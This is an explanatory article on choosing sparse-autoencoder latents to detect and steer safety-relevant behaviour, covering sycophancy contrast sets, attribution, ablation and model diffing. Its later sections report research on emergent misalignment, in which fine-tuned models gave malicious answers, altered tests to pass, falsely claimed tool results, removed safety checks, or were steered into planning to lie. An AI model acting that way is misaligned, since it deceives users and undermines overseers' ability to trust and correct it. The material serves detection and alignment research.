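For example, suppose 60% of the sycophantic replies in a contrast set contain an exclamation mark, compared with 30% of the candid ones. With 20 replies of each kind, a latent for exclamation marks differs between the two groups by two standard errors, which is far from significant after correcting for 12 million tests. The difference becomes significant with about 170 replies of each kind, and reaches 20 standard errors with 2,000. An investigator who responds to doubt by collecting more of the same prompts will therefore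 become very confident in a latent that only detects punctuation.

A latent for the word "wait" can separate text that contains reasoning from text that doesn't very well, without representing anything about reasoning. Comparisons of these two kinds of text seem to select such latents often. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* took the 100 latents with the highest Cohen's d in this comparison, found the words that each latent fires on most strongly, and inserted a few of those words into ordinary text. This activated between 45% and 90% of the latents, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

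The same study suggests that sparsity makes SAEs prone to this. In its simplified model, an activation consists of a fixed cue, such as the direction for "wait", and a varied part whose direction changes with the reasoning. With a sparsity penalty of λ, the best code shrinks every coordinate by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 to zero. If the cue and the varied part both have length 1 and λ is 0.2, the cue keeps a length of 0.9. If the varied part is spread over 900 directions, each coordinate is typically about 0.03, well below the cut-off of 0.1, and the code keeps less than a thousandth of the varied part's squared length. The researchers use this model to motivate their experiments, not to describe how SAEs train. Still, deception and sycophancy also take many forms, so their latents may well favour the stock phrases that go with them.

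Language is an easily overlooked confound. Upadhyaya and Sikdar translated several thousand ethically doubtful questions about technology into seven languages and put them to chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used language models to label each response as harmful or not. In every layer, they selected the five latents whose activity best predicted a harmful response in a given language, and the five that best identified the language itself. For each harm latent, they took the highest cosine similarity to any of the language latents, then averaged the five values. In the last third of the layers, the average was about 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen, but only about 0.1 in Gemma.

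Setting the Hindi harm latents to zero for the first 100 tokens of each reply made harmful responses less common in all three models. But Llama and Qwen also wrote noticeably less of their replies in Hindi, while Gemma kept replying in Hindi. In another experiment, replacing the Vietnamese harm latents with the Chinese ones cut the share of lines in Vietnamese by 61 percentage points in Qwen, where the two sets pointed in similar directions. Choosing safety latents at right angles to the language latents kept the output in Vietnamese but reduced harmful responses by only 12%, instead of 20%.

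Upadhyaya and Sikdar chose the harm latents within one language at a time, for instance by comparing harmful and harmless prompts in Hindi. This rules out a latent that merely detects Hindi, but not one that detects only harmful requests in Hindi. To rule out the second kind, the contrast set has to include both harmful and harmless prompts in each of several languages, and the investigator has to check that the same latent passes in all of them. The study did not test whether using more prompts would change the selection.

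### A contrast set for sycophancy

Here, sycophancy means agreeing with a user because the user wants agreement, when the model has reason to know better. The latents that Templeton and colleagues found for it fire on lavish praise, sarcastic praise and expressions of empathy. Comparing effusive replies with neutral ones would find latents like these, along with latents for warmth and exclamation marks. These latents may not track sycophancy as defined here, because a sycophantic reply can be curt and praise can be deserved.

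A better design varies what the user believes separately from what the reply claims. The user is asking for the capital of Australia and mentions a guess, either Sydney or Canberra, and the reply names one of the two:

| | Reply names Sydney | Reply names Canberra |
|---|---|---|
| User guesses Sydney | Sycophantic agreement | Honest correction |
| User guesses Canberra | Plain error | Honest agreement |

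Every user message appears twice and so does every reply, so no single word is unique to the sycophantic case. A latent for agreement fires in both cells where the reply agrees with the user, one for false statements fires in both cells where the reply names Sydney, and one for mistaken users fires in both cells where the user guesses Sydney. The investigator wants a latent that fires much more in the sycophantic cell (top left) than in any of the other three. A suitable score is the latent's mean activation in that cell minus its highest mean activation in any other cell.

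To control for tone, format and language, the investigator writes warm and curt versions, in prose and in bullet points, in English, Hindi and Vietnamese. Each version includes all four cells. Each latent's score is its worst result in any tone, format or language. All activations should come from the same position, such as the end of the reply. The questions should be ones the model answers correctly when the prompt mentions no guess, because otherwise some answers that look sycophantic would be due to ignorance.

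This takes more questions than the simple comparison. On any one question, a latent that only tracks agreement has an even chance of activating slightly more strongly for sycophantic than for honest agreement. The probability that it does so on all of 28 questions is about 4 in a billion, just under the Bonferroni threshold. With four prompts per question, 28 questions require 112 prompts. Translations don't count as new questions, because the same accident of wording or subject may carry over.

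Because the investigator wrote the replies, a latent that passes may represent sycophancy in text the model reads rather than the model's own sycophancy. A follow-up should use the model's own answers, comparing questions on which it gives in to the user with similar ones on which it doesn't. The design also requires questions with a right answer, so it doesn't work for feedback on a poem. For that case, the investigator could present the same poem once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, followed by identical praise. A latent that only represents praise would fire equally on both.

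### Precision and recall

The *precision* of a selection is the share of its latents that are relevant to the concern. An investigator can check it by examining each latent. Templeton and colleagues list ten latents under deception and social manipulation. Most have descriptions such as people misleading others, but one is for text that expresses an opinion and another is for empathy. A reader can question those two right away and test the rest on new prompts.

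A latent can be relevant because it detects something or because it affects the model's output. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied GPT-2 small as it completed sentences in which one person gives something to another, and found 15 latents that fired far more for one recipient's name than for others. With all 15 removed at once, the model was still right on 98% of prompts. The more selective latents tended to have less effect on the output (correlation −0.56). This is one task on one small model, but it shows that every latent in a selection can be a true detector even if the model depends on few of them. Measuring a latent's effect requires attribution or ablation.

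*Recall* is the share of all relevant latents that the selection includes. It can't be measured here because nobody has a full list of the relevant latents. Sampling the rest of the dictionary doesn't help much. If 1,000 of 12 million live latents were relevant to deception, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about one, and the investigator might not recognise it if it were an absorbing latent.

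The method ecologists use to count fish in a lake gives a rough lower limit on the number of relevant latents. Suppose one search finds 40 latents that pass testing, and a separate search with different prompts finds 30, including 12 of the first 40. The second search therefore found 30% of the first search's latents. If it also found 30% of all relevant latents, its 30 latents imply a total of about 100. But both searches are more likely to find latents that fire strongly and often, so they overlap more than independent searches would, and the true number is probably higher.

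Recall is easier to judge when researchers have planted what the method should find. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* used documents in which the researchers had chosen which topics would matter. In one test with five topics, the 25 latents selected in at least 95 of the 100 simulations included evidence of all five, which is full recall of the topics, though not necessarily of the latents for each one. Researchers can do a similar check for safety concerns using language models with planted goals.

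## Selecting latents by their effect on the output

A contrast set shows which latents fire when a concern is present, but those latents may have little effect on the output. Researchers can instead estimate how much each latent contributed to the output. They choose a number that describes the output, such as how much more likely the model is to produce one next word than another, and work out how much that number would change if they switched the latent off.

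### Attribution

The number is often a difference between two logits. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. Call the number m(x), where x is the residual-stream vector at one token. Ablating latent i, which means setting it to zero, removes its contribution fᵢdᵢ from x. Its exact effect on the output is therefore

Eᵢ = m(x) − m(x − fᵢ dᵢ)

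Measuring this requires running the rest of the model again with the changed vector. The gradient ∇m gives a quicker estimate. It lists how fast m changes with each coordinate of x, so a small change v in x moves m by about v · ∇m. Putting v = −fᵢdᵢ gives

Eᵢ ≈ fᵢ (dᵢ · ∇m)

The right-hand side is the latent's *attribution*. To have a large attribution, a latent needs both a high activation and a direction that the output is sensitive to. A latent that fires at 20 but whose direction has a dot product of 0.01 with the gradient has an attribution of 0.2. Another that fires at 4 with a dot product of 0.5 has an attribution of 2, so it ranks higher.

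Attribution takes much less computation than ablation. A prompt of 100 tokens with 300 active latents on each has 30,000 activations to ablate, and each needs its own forward pass. Attribution uses one forward and one backward pass to get the gradient at every token, then one dot product for each activation. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so ablation takes about 10,000 times as much computation as attribution in this example. Templeton and colleagues often used attribution to make a shortlist and then ablated only the latents on it.

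### The Kobe Bryant example

Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". They measured the logit of the right answer, "Sacramento", minus the logit of "Albany", the capital to which Sonnet gave the next highest probability. To check the attributions, they also ablated every active latent.

The five latents with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which roughly match the steps a person would take to reach the answer. The same five had the highest attribution, in a slightly different order. Of the ten latents with the highest attribution, eight were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with three of the ten with the highest activation. The Lakers latent ranked 70th by activation and the California latent 97th,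 so someone reading down a list sorted by activation would probably have stopped before reaching them.

They then asked the model for the biggest rival of Bryant's team (the answer is Boston). The Bryant and Lakers latents again had the largest effects, followed by latents for rivals and enemies, but the California and Los Angeles latents now had little effect. Because both prompts are about Bryant, this change suggests that attribution had found latents involved in the particular question.

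Across this prompt and one about a man who wants to be alone, attribution correlated with the ablation effect at about 0.81, and activation at only 0.12. Two prompts are a very small sample, and Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant example "somewhat cherry-picked". When they replaced "Albany" with other baseline tokens, the top latents were sometimes about trivia questions or places in general. On some other prompts, the top latents mostly reflected the words of the prompt or the answer and revealed no intermediate steps. The team also used attribution to find latents that contribute to Sonnet's refusals of harmful requests.

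### Why activation is a poor guide to effect

Suppose two latents always fire together at the same strength, but only one affects the answer. Both correlate equally well with the answer, so recording their activations on more ordinary prompts would not help distinguish them. Ablating each in turn would show which one affects the answer, as would computing the gradient with respect to each.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this. Ordinary prompts reveal how the output varies only along the directions in which their activations differ. The activations of eleven prompts differ in at most ten of thousands of independent directions, and ablating or steering a latent usually moves the activations in some other direction. A score computed only from those activations and outputs then cannot determine the size or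 even the sign of the effect, unless the researcher assumes more about how the model responds.

They tested this on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks such as naming capitals and doing simple arithmetic. Among ablations that changed the output, attribution predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, and linear probes did so in 17% to 35%. The probes scored below the 50% expected from guessing the direction at random, partly because the scoring counts a prediction of no change as wrong. The probes read only the last token, so they predict no change for a latent that fires only on earlier ones.

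Comparing whole selections is fairer. Guo and colleagues chose up to ten latents per task by each method and ablated them together on new prompts. In every model and task, the latents chosen by attribution had a larger effect than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe weights. In most cases, they also had a larger effect than those chosen by difference in mean activation. In one example, which Guo and colleagues picked after seeing the overall results, Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that an activation-based method ranked first hardly changed this probability, but ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

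### OpenAI's comparison of completions

The Bryant prompt has a one-word answer. For misbehaviour that takes a whole reply, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used attribution at OpenAI to compare a bad reply with a good one. The procedure is:

1. Find prompts to which the model sometimes replies badly and sometimes well, and sample a completion of each kind from the same prompt.
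2. For each completion, compute the gradient of its log loss with respect to the middle-layer activations at every token of the prompt. The log loss is lower when the model finds the completion more likely.
3. Compute every latent's attribution and average it over the tokens of the prompt.
4. Subtract the average for the good completion from the average for the bad one, average this difference over all the pairs, and keep the 100 latents with the largest result.
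5. Steer the model with each of the 100, sample new completions, and have GPT-5 grade them.

The SAEs that OpenAI typically uses have about 2 million latents, so the last step would be far too expensive without the shortlist.

The attribution formula differs slightly from Anthropic's. At one prompt token it is

δᵢ = −(g · dᵢ)((x − x̄) · dᵢ)

where g is the gradient of the log loss and x̄ is the average activation vector over a large set of prompts. The minus sign makes δᵢ positive when the latent's direction makes the completion more likely. The formula compares the activation with its average instead of with zero, and it uses how far the activation vector extends along dᵢ, ignoring the encoder. A latent that the SAE counts as inactive can therefore still get a score.

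Both completions follow the same prompt, so comparing activations on the prompt would show no difference, and only the gradients differ. Suppose the activation extends 3 units further than average along a latent's direction, and g · dᵢ is −0.2 for the bad completion and 0.1 for the good one. The attributions are then 0.6 and −0.3, and the latent's score is 0.9.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried this on two models. The first had been fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned, an effect called emergent misalignment. Using 35 pairs of completions, they found that many of the top latents promoted words such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "hacker". They used 148 pairs for the second model, which sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have.

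Each latent chosen by attribution was tested by turning it down in the misaligned model and up in a separate, well-behaved one. The same test was run on the 100 latents whose activation differed most between the two models, which is how OpenAI had earlier found latents for misaligned personas. In both cases, more of the latents chosen by attribution could change the behaviour, in either direction, and their average effect was larger.

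This favours attribution, but attribution compared pairs of replies from a single model, while the other method compared two models. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from the gradient and how much from the pairs. In practice, it may matter more that attribution needs only the misbehaving model to make its shortlist, so it works when there is no good copy to compare against.

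The same latent had the largest effect of any tested in both case studies. Turning it up in the well-behaved models increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Searching the labels for either behaviour would probably have missed this latent, because GPT-5 described the text that most activates it as long political argument and emotionally charged commentary, and the replies under steering as provocative and incendiary.

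Dupre la Tour and Mossing distinguish attribution, which identifies latents that were active and made a completion more likely, from ranking latents by the gradient alone, which also identifies inactive latents that could make it more likely. They therefore recommend using completions that the model itself produced, because its latents did not cause a reply written by someone else.

### Input latents and output latents

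In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) separate latents that detect something in the text from latents that drive what the model writes. A latent's *input score* is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens its decoder direction most promotes. A latent that fires on "primary" and also promotes "primary" has a high input score.

The *output score* measures what happens when the researcher turns the latent up strongly on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". For the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, let p be its probability, r its rank among all possible next tokens and V the size of the vocabulary. Then

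P = (1 − r/V) p

and the output score is P with the latent turned up minus P without it. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the bracket is close to 1 for any likely token, and the score is roughly the probability that the latent adds to its best token.

They computed both scores for 100 latents in every layer of two Gemma 2 models. High input scores were common in the first half of the layers, and high output scores in the last third. Latents in the layers between tended to score low on both, and few latents in any layer scored high on both. One latent in layer 8 fires on "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Turning it up a little did nothing, and turning it up a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 promotes "hair" but doesn't fire on it, with an input score of 0 and an output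 score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it made the model write fluently about a girl with messy hair.

Choosing latents by output score made steering work better. Arad and colleagues counted how often the steered text contained one of a latent's 20 tokens. When they kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.9, the average rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 per text to between 1.1 and 1.4. Dropping latents at random made no significant difference. But the test and the selection partly measure the same thing, because the output score already measures whether the latent promotes those tokens.

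AxBench, a steering benchmark, provides a more independent test. It uses a language model to grade whether the text contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the user's instructions. After latents scoring below 0.1 were filtered out, steering Gemma 2 9B achieved AxBench scores of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's published SAE scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Their own runs without the filter scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter itself accounts for a gain of 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the filter.

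To monitor a model for deception, an investigator needs a latent that detects it, even if that latent has a low output score. Explaining why the model deceived someone, or stopping it, requires a latent that drives the output. A latent can also keep detecting the same thing while losing its effect on the output. When Munigety rephrased the prompts for GPT-2 small, the latents for particular names kept firing in much the same way, but their effect on the answer dropped substantially.

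The output score can miss latents that matter for safety because it depends on particular tokens. For example, a latent that makes the model leave out inconvenient facts may have no characteristic words, so it would score close to zero. Arad and colleagues also tested only single latents from the residual stream, but several latents together may have effects that none has alone.

Later studies combine an effect test with a comparison of prompts. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, first took the 300 latents whose firing rates differed most between safety-related and neutral text. They then kept those that changed the model's output when turned up, leaving 75 to 300 depending on the model. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that taking the latents with the highest activation-based scores is not the best selection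 method for steering. Latents pointing in a similar direction to a probe tended to steer about equally well, so the paper suggests that when a feature has split into several latents, those should be added to the selection.

Khan and colleagues measured how far they had to turn up each latent to raise the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Latents with many close neighbours in the dictionary tended to need a smaller increase, with a rank correlation as strong as −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B and weaker elsewhere. If two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding 4 units of one also adds 2 units along the other, so neighbours that promote the same behaviour add to the effect. Neighbours that do something else would cause side effects, so the latents that are easiest to steer with may be among the least specific. The study did not measure these side effects.

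### Matched tests of interventions

One reason to intervene on selected latents is the hope of changing one behaviour and little else. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, tested this with the refusal of harmful requests. They compared ablating a set of latents with steering along a single vector, computed from the model's activations without an SAE. A weak intervention can look precise simply because it barely changes the model, so they used several controls:

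| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Equal effect on the behaviour | One method looks harmless because it is weaker |
| Equal total change to the activations | One method works better because it disturbs the model more |
| Steering at the SAE's layer only | A vector spread over all layers makes a poor rival |
| A vector built only from the selected latents' directions | The two methods work in different parts of the space |
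| Ablating random latents | Removing any large set would do the same |
| Checking that replies are coherent | A grader mistakes gibberish for misbehaviour |
| A second grader | The result depends on one grader's errors |

In Gemma 2 9B, when ablation and the vector produced coherent harmful replies at about the same rate, ablation did not consistently have fewer side effects. Ablating 800 latents left the model's scores in general knowledge and school mathematics slightly higher than the vector did, while ablating 1,600 left them about 2 and 5 points lower. Luo and colleagues also compared the methods with equal total change to the activations. Ablation, which acted at one layer, changed the behaviour in 7 to 10 percentage points more cases than a vector spread over all the layers, but in 3 to 29 points fewer than the vector applied at that same single layer. It also did worse than the vector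 built from the selected latents' own directions, clearly so at the two larger strengths.

Ablation kept a large advantage over the all-layer vector on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B. Luo and colleagues did not run the single-layer comparison on those models, so the advantage might disappear there too.

The side effects depended on the latents, the model and the direction of the change. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating 800 selected latents left scores on general knowledge and school mathematics nearly unchanged. Ablating 1,600 random ones cut the mathematics score from 70% to 38% on one set of runs but hardly changed the general knowledge score, so testing only general knowledge would have missed the damage. In Gemma 2 2B, changing even the selected latents left mathematics scores 44 to 50 points lower than using the vector did. One grader judged 48% of the smaller model's replies harmful and coherent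 at the highest of three settings, but a second grader found that fewer than 1% carried out the request.

For the 9B model, turning latents up to strengthen refusals was worse than using the vector. Reducing harmful replies from 91% to 30% lowered the mathematics score by 19 points with latents and by 3 with the vector.

Luo and colleagues chose latents by their direction, not by attribution, so the experiment does not show how well a set chosen by attribution would work. The sets were also large, since 1,600 latents is a tenth of the roughly 16,000 in the dictionary. No single latent controlled the behaviour. Ablating the strongest one alone changed it in at most 4% of cases.

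### Saturation and cancellation

Attribution assumes that the output changes at a constant rate as the latent goes from its current value to zero. Suppose the output is a probability, calculated as 1/(1 + e^−z), and one latent contributes all of z = 10. The probability is then 0.99995 and its gradient is 0.000045, so the attribution is 10 × 0.000045 = 0.00045. Ablating the latent lowers the probability to 0.5, a drop about 1,100 times as large. Attribution underestimates the effect because the latent has already raised the probability so close to 1 that small changes in the latent barely affect it.

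*Integrated gradients* solves this by averaging the gradient at several points between zero and the current value. In the example, ten evenly spaced points give an estimate of 0.50, which is correct to two decimal places. The method needs a forward and backward pass for each point, but still far fewer passes than ablating every latent would. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports a benchmark of methods for finding the parts of a model that matter for a task, with higher scores being better. On four arithmetic tasks, the gradient at a single point scored 0.14, while integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20. On four grammar tasks, the two methods scored almost the same. These results are for attention heads and MLPs, not SAE latents, but the same flat regions of the model would affect both.

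Using logits instead of probabilities avoids saturation in the final step, but saturation also occurs in attention, where the model turns scores into weights that sum to 1. When nearly all the weight is on one token, small changes to the scores barely change the weights. *AtP* (2024) corrects for this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the steps after that.

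The method also handles effects that cancel. If a latent raises the output by 3 through one part of the model and lowers it by 2 through another, its true effect is 1. If the gradient estimates the first effect as 2.1 instead of 3, the attribution is only 0.1. The method randomly leaves out parts of the backward pass so that the two effects don't cancel every time. To estimate what the ranking still missed, a researcher can set aside the top-ranked components and ablate random groups of the rest. If this hardly changes the output, large missed effects are unlikely.

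Steering pushes latents far outside the range where attribution is reliable. Guo and colleagues found that attribution had the right sign for nearly all latents when they moved the activations by as much as the latent's highest observed value. At five times that value, the actual effect per unit differed from the attribution by more than half in most cases. Templeton and colleagues used the same multiple on the secrecy latent that made Claude plan to lie, so an attribution computed in ordinary use gives little indication of whether such an experiment will work.

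### The choice of output measure

A latent's attribution reflects only its effect on the chosen output measure. If a latent raises the logits of "Sacramento" and "Albany" by 2 each, its attribution for the difference between them is zero. If the measure were instead the logit of "Sacramento" minus the average logit of all tokens, the same latent would have a high attribution, because it makes the model more likely to name a city. An investigator studying a false "yes" could similarly compare its logit with that of "no", which finds latents that favour one answer over the other, or with the average of all tokens, which also finds latents that promote short answers.

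Attribution methods can also measure a latent's effect on a probe rather than on the model. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained probes on a dictionary for GPT-2 small to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They used three attribution methods to explain the probe's score, then steered each of 116 latents and measured how far GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved. For the nonlinear probe, the methods agreed fairly well, with rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlation with the size of the effects on GPT-2 was only 0.20 to 0.28, and they did not predict the direction. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that they are right about the model, since they may all be explaining the probe.

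Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested attribution on sentences they had edited, so that they knew which change mattered. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, attribution picked out the latents whose activation had changed, with an AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only word with a clear sentiment, the AUROC was 0.52. A model can also misbehave by leaving something out, such as a warning it should have given, and latents that should have fired but didn't may be hard to find with attribution.

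### Effects spread over latents and layers

Checking attributions against ablation does not catch every error, because ablation can miss effects too. Suppose two latents are active and either is enough to produce an answer. Ablating one leaves the answer unchanged, because the other still produces it, and the gradient is also zero. Ablating both reveals the effect. Integrated gradients can also find it if the researcher scales all the latents down together instead of one at a time.

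Real models seem to have such backups. In Munigety's experiment, the model preferred the right name by an average of 3.7 logits. Ablating one name latent lowered this preference by 0.7 logits, but ablating all 15 rarely changed the answer. Those latents accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activations, and the rest may have been enough to identify the name.

Part of the output can also come from the SAE's reconstruction error, x − x̂, which no latent captures. The gradient's dot product with this error, ∇m · (x − x̂), estimates how large that part is. If it is large, even a perfect ranking of the latents would leave much of the output unexplained.

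The relevant computation may also happen in a layer the SAE doesn't cover. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs only on the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, and they suspect that attribution was uninformative on some prompts because most of the relevant computation happened before or after that point. Dictionaries at every layer would cover those steps but lead to double counting. If a deception feature passes unchanged from layer 30 to layer 31, ablating it at either layer has the same effect, so adding the two latents' attributions counts that effect twice.

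### Behaviour without a telltale token

Attribution is easiest to use when the behaviour can be identified from one token, such as "Sacramento". Flattery or a misleading tone can run through a whole reply without depending on any particular word. OpenAI's method uses the likelihood of the entire completion instead of a single token, but that likelihood depends on every choice of wording. The method can therefore have the same confounds as a contrast set, such as bullet points that appear mostly in the flattering replies.

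*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) changes the dictionary instead, by training the SAE on activations averaged over a whole turn of a conversation. An ordinary SAE has to reconstruct each token's activations separately, so many of its latents detect words or bits of syntax and fire on only a few tokens. Turn-averaged latents represent characteristics of the turn as a whole. Researchers can then estimate how latents in one turn affect those in later turns, which involves far fewer connections than working token by token. But averaging removes information about where in the turn something happened, so it is better suited to detecting a misleading tone than a single false sentence. The paper therefore also trains an SAE with both turn-level and token-level latents.

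## Comparing a model before and after training

Some misbehaviour appears only after a round of training. An investigator who still has the earlier version of the model can run the same prompts through both versions and ignore every latent whose activity barely changed. Researchers call this *model diffing*.

The comparison rules out most of the latents in a dictionary. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models and found that only 7% to 27% of latents changed their average activation at all. A small fraction of those accounted for most of the total change. Even 7% of a dictionary with 2 million latents is 140,000, so investigators test only the latents that changed most.

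### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced this at OpenAI and found the same effect after fine-tuning on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, the team had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions and give each one a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. A model fine-tuned on wrong advice about cars was asked for ten quick ways to make money, and its first suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

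The test for misalignment used 44 prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5 for malicious intent, and answers graded 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. Training on any of the sets of wrong answers made the model misaligned, but training on the matching sets of correct answers did not.

Researchers would have had little basis for choosing which feature labels to search for here, because the training data was about insecure code or brake pads, the model became generally malicious, and it was unclear what inside the model connected the two.

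### From 2.1 million latents to ten

Wang and colleagues trained an SAE on the middle layer of the base model, which is GPT-4o before OpenAI trained it to be a chatbot. It had 2.1 million latents, with 64 active on each token. They narrowed these down as follows:

1. Run the 44 prompts through the original and the fine-tuned chat models, and average each latent's activation over all tokens outside the system message.
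2. Subtract the original's average from the fine-tuned model's. Average this difference over nine misaligned models, one trained on insecure code and eight on obviously wrong answers, and number the latents from the largest increase down.
3. Keep the top 1,000, about 0.05% of the dictionary.
4. Steer the original model with each of the 1,000, adding the latent's decoder direction at every token at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation vector, and grade the answers.
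5. Take the 40 latents that caused the most misalignment, try 15 strengths for each, and use the highest strength that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
6. Keep the ten that control misalignment most strongly.

The ten remaining latents ranked 10th, 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd by increase in activation. The nine latents with the largest increases all failed the steering test, and a shortlist of 100 would have left out six of the ten. The size of the increase is therefore useful for narrowing 2.1 million latents to 1,000, but it is a poor guide to which of those 1,000 matter.

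The ranking in step 2 uses prompts chosen because they bring out the misbehaviour. An investigator looking for an unknown problem would not have such prompts, so Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking with 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead. The four latents with the strongest effects now ranked between 45th and 73rd, though two of the other six fell out of the top 1,000. Wang and colleagues did not find a way to do the steering test without knowing which behaviour to grade.

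### The toxic persona latent

Latent #10 had the strongest effect on misalignment. In web text, it fires most on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a fighter pilot joking about the people he shot at. In chats, it fires on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activation separates these role-playing jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" latent. Six of the other nine latents are related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

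Turning the latent up in the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. When offered one wish, the steered model responded with a wish for unlimited control over the lives of all people. At the strengths needed to cause misalignment, some answers were also incoherent or ended abruptly. Turning the latent down in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), turning it down almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

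Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training on web text, some of them malicious. A malicious character is more likely to give wrong advice, so fine-tuning can fit wrong answers by making that character more active, which also brings out its other habits. They tested part of this by steering the original model with latent #10, without fine-tuning, and measuring its loss on each dataset. The loss fell on every set of wrong advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Training on wrong advice therefore directly favors activating this latent, although other changes to the model may also lower the loss.

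### Predicting misalignment

The increase in latent #10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the study. The test is only partly independent, because nine of the misaligned models were also used to rank the latents. But the models trained on correct or subtly wrong answers were not used in the ranking, and the latent classified them correctly too.

Wang and colleagues also propose using the latent as an early warning. They mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions and found that misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad. The latent's activation had already risen substantially when only 5% of the data was bad. This is good evidence that the latent can flag suspicious training data, but weaker evidence about the model itself, since nobody showed that the models trained on 5% bad data ever misbehaved.

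In a second case, closer to what a developer might face, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating at programming tasks, such as altering the tests that check the code. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but latent #10 was more active than in a comparison model that had learned not to cheat. Other tests did find problems. The model more often claimed to have answers that required tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that stood in the way of its task.

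In a preliminary search, they steered with the 100 latents that this model activated most on the new tests after fine-tuning. One latent, which fires on conversations where one character lies to another, had the second-largest effect on false claims about tools. A deception latent that rises after training and also passes a steering test is a much better candidate than one chosen by its label alone, which is how DeLeeuw and colleagues chose theirs.

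### Undoing it with retraining

The misalignment was easy to reverse. OpenAI reports that it took 6,000 examples to cause the problem, but fine-tuning the insecure-code model on just 120 examples of secure code, over 30 steps, brought its misalignment score to 0%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, brought the score to 0.5% after 35 steps.

However, on a broader set of tests than the score covers, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, and its toxic persona latent was still more active than in the original GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues suggest that retraining on an unrelated subject mainly suppresses the spread of the misbehaviour. They do not claim that light retraining would fix other kinds of misalignment.

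### Latents whose activity fell

A list of the largest increases leaves out anything that training weakened. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 latents in the same ranking whose activation fell the most. Increasing the activation of several of them made the misaligned models behave well again.

Many of the ten most effective latents were for giving advice or answering questions. The most effective, #−1, was also the one whose activation had fallen the most. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" latent. On web text it fires on instructional, explanatory writing, and in chats it fires most on the marker that opens each assistant reply. Turning it down made answers whimsical and abstract, and turning it up made them neutral and practical. Turning it up also brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned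 models, while turning up the other nine made answers less coherent.

Restoring most of these latents corrects a misaligned model, but turning them down in the original model often causes little misalignment. The toxic persona latent can both cause misalignment and correct it. OpenAI concludes that some latents drive the misbehaviour and others protect against it. Either step of the original search would have missed the protective latents, because the first ranked latents by how much their activation increased and the second tested whether they could misalign the original model. Checking both ends of the ranking for GPT-4o doubles the shortlist to 2,000 latents, still only about 0.1% of the dictionary, and each needs a test on the misaligned model as well as the original.

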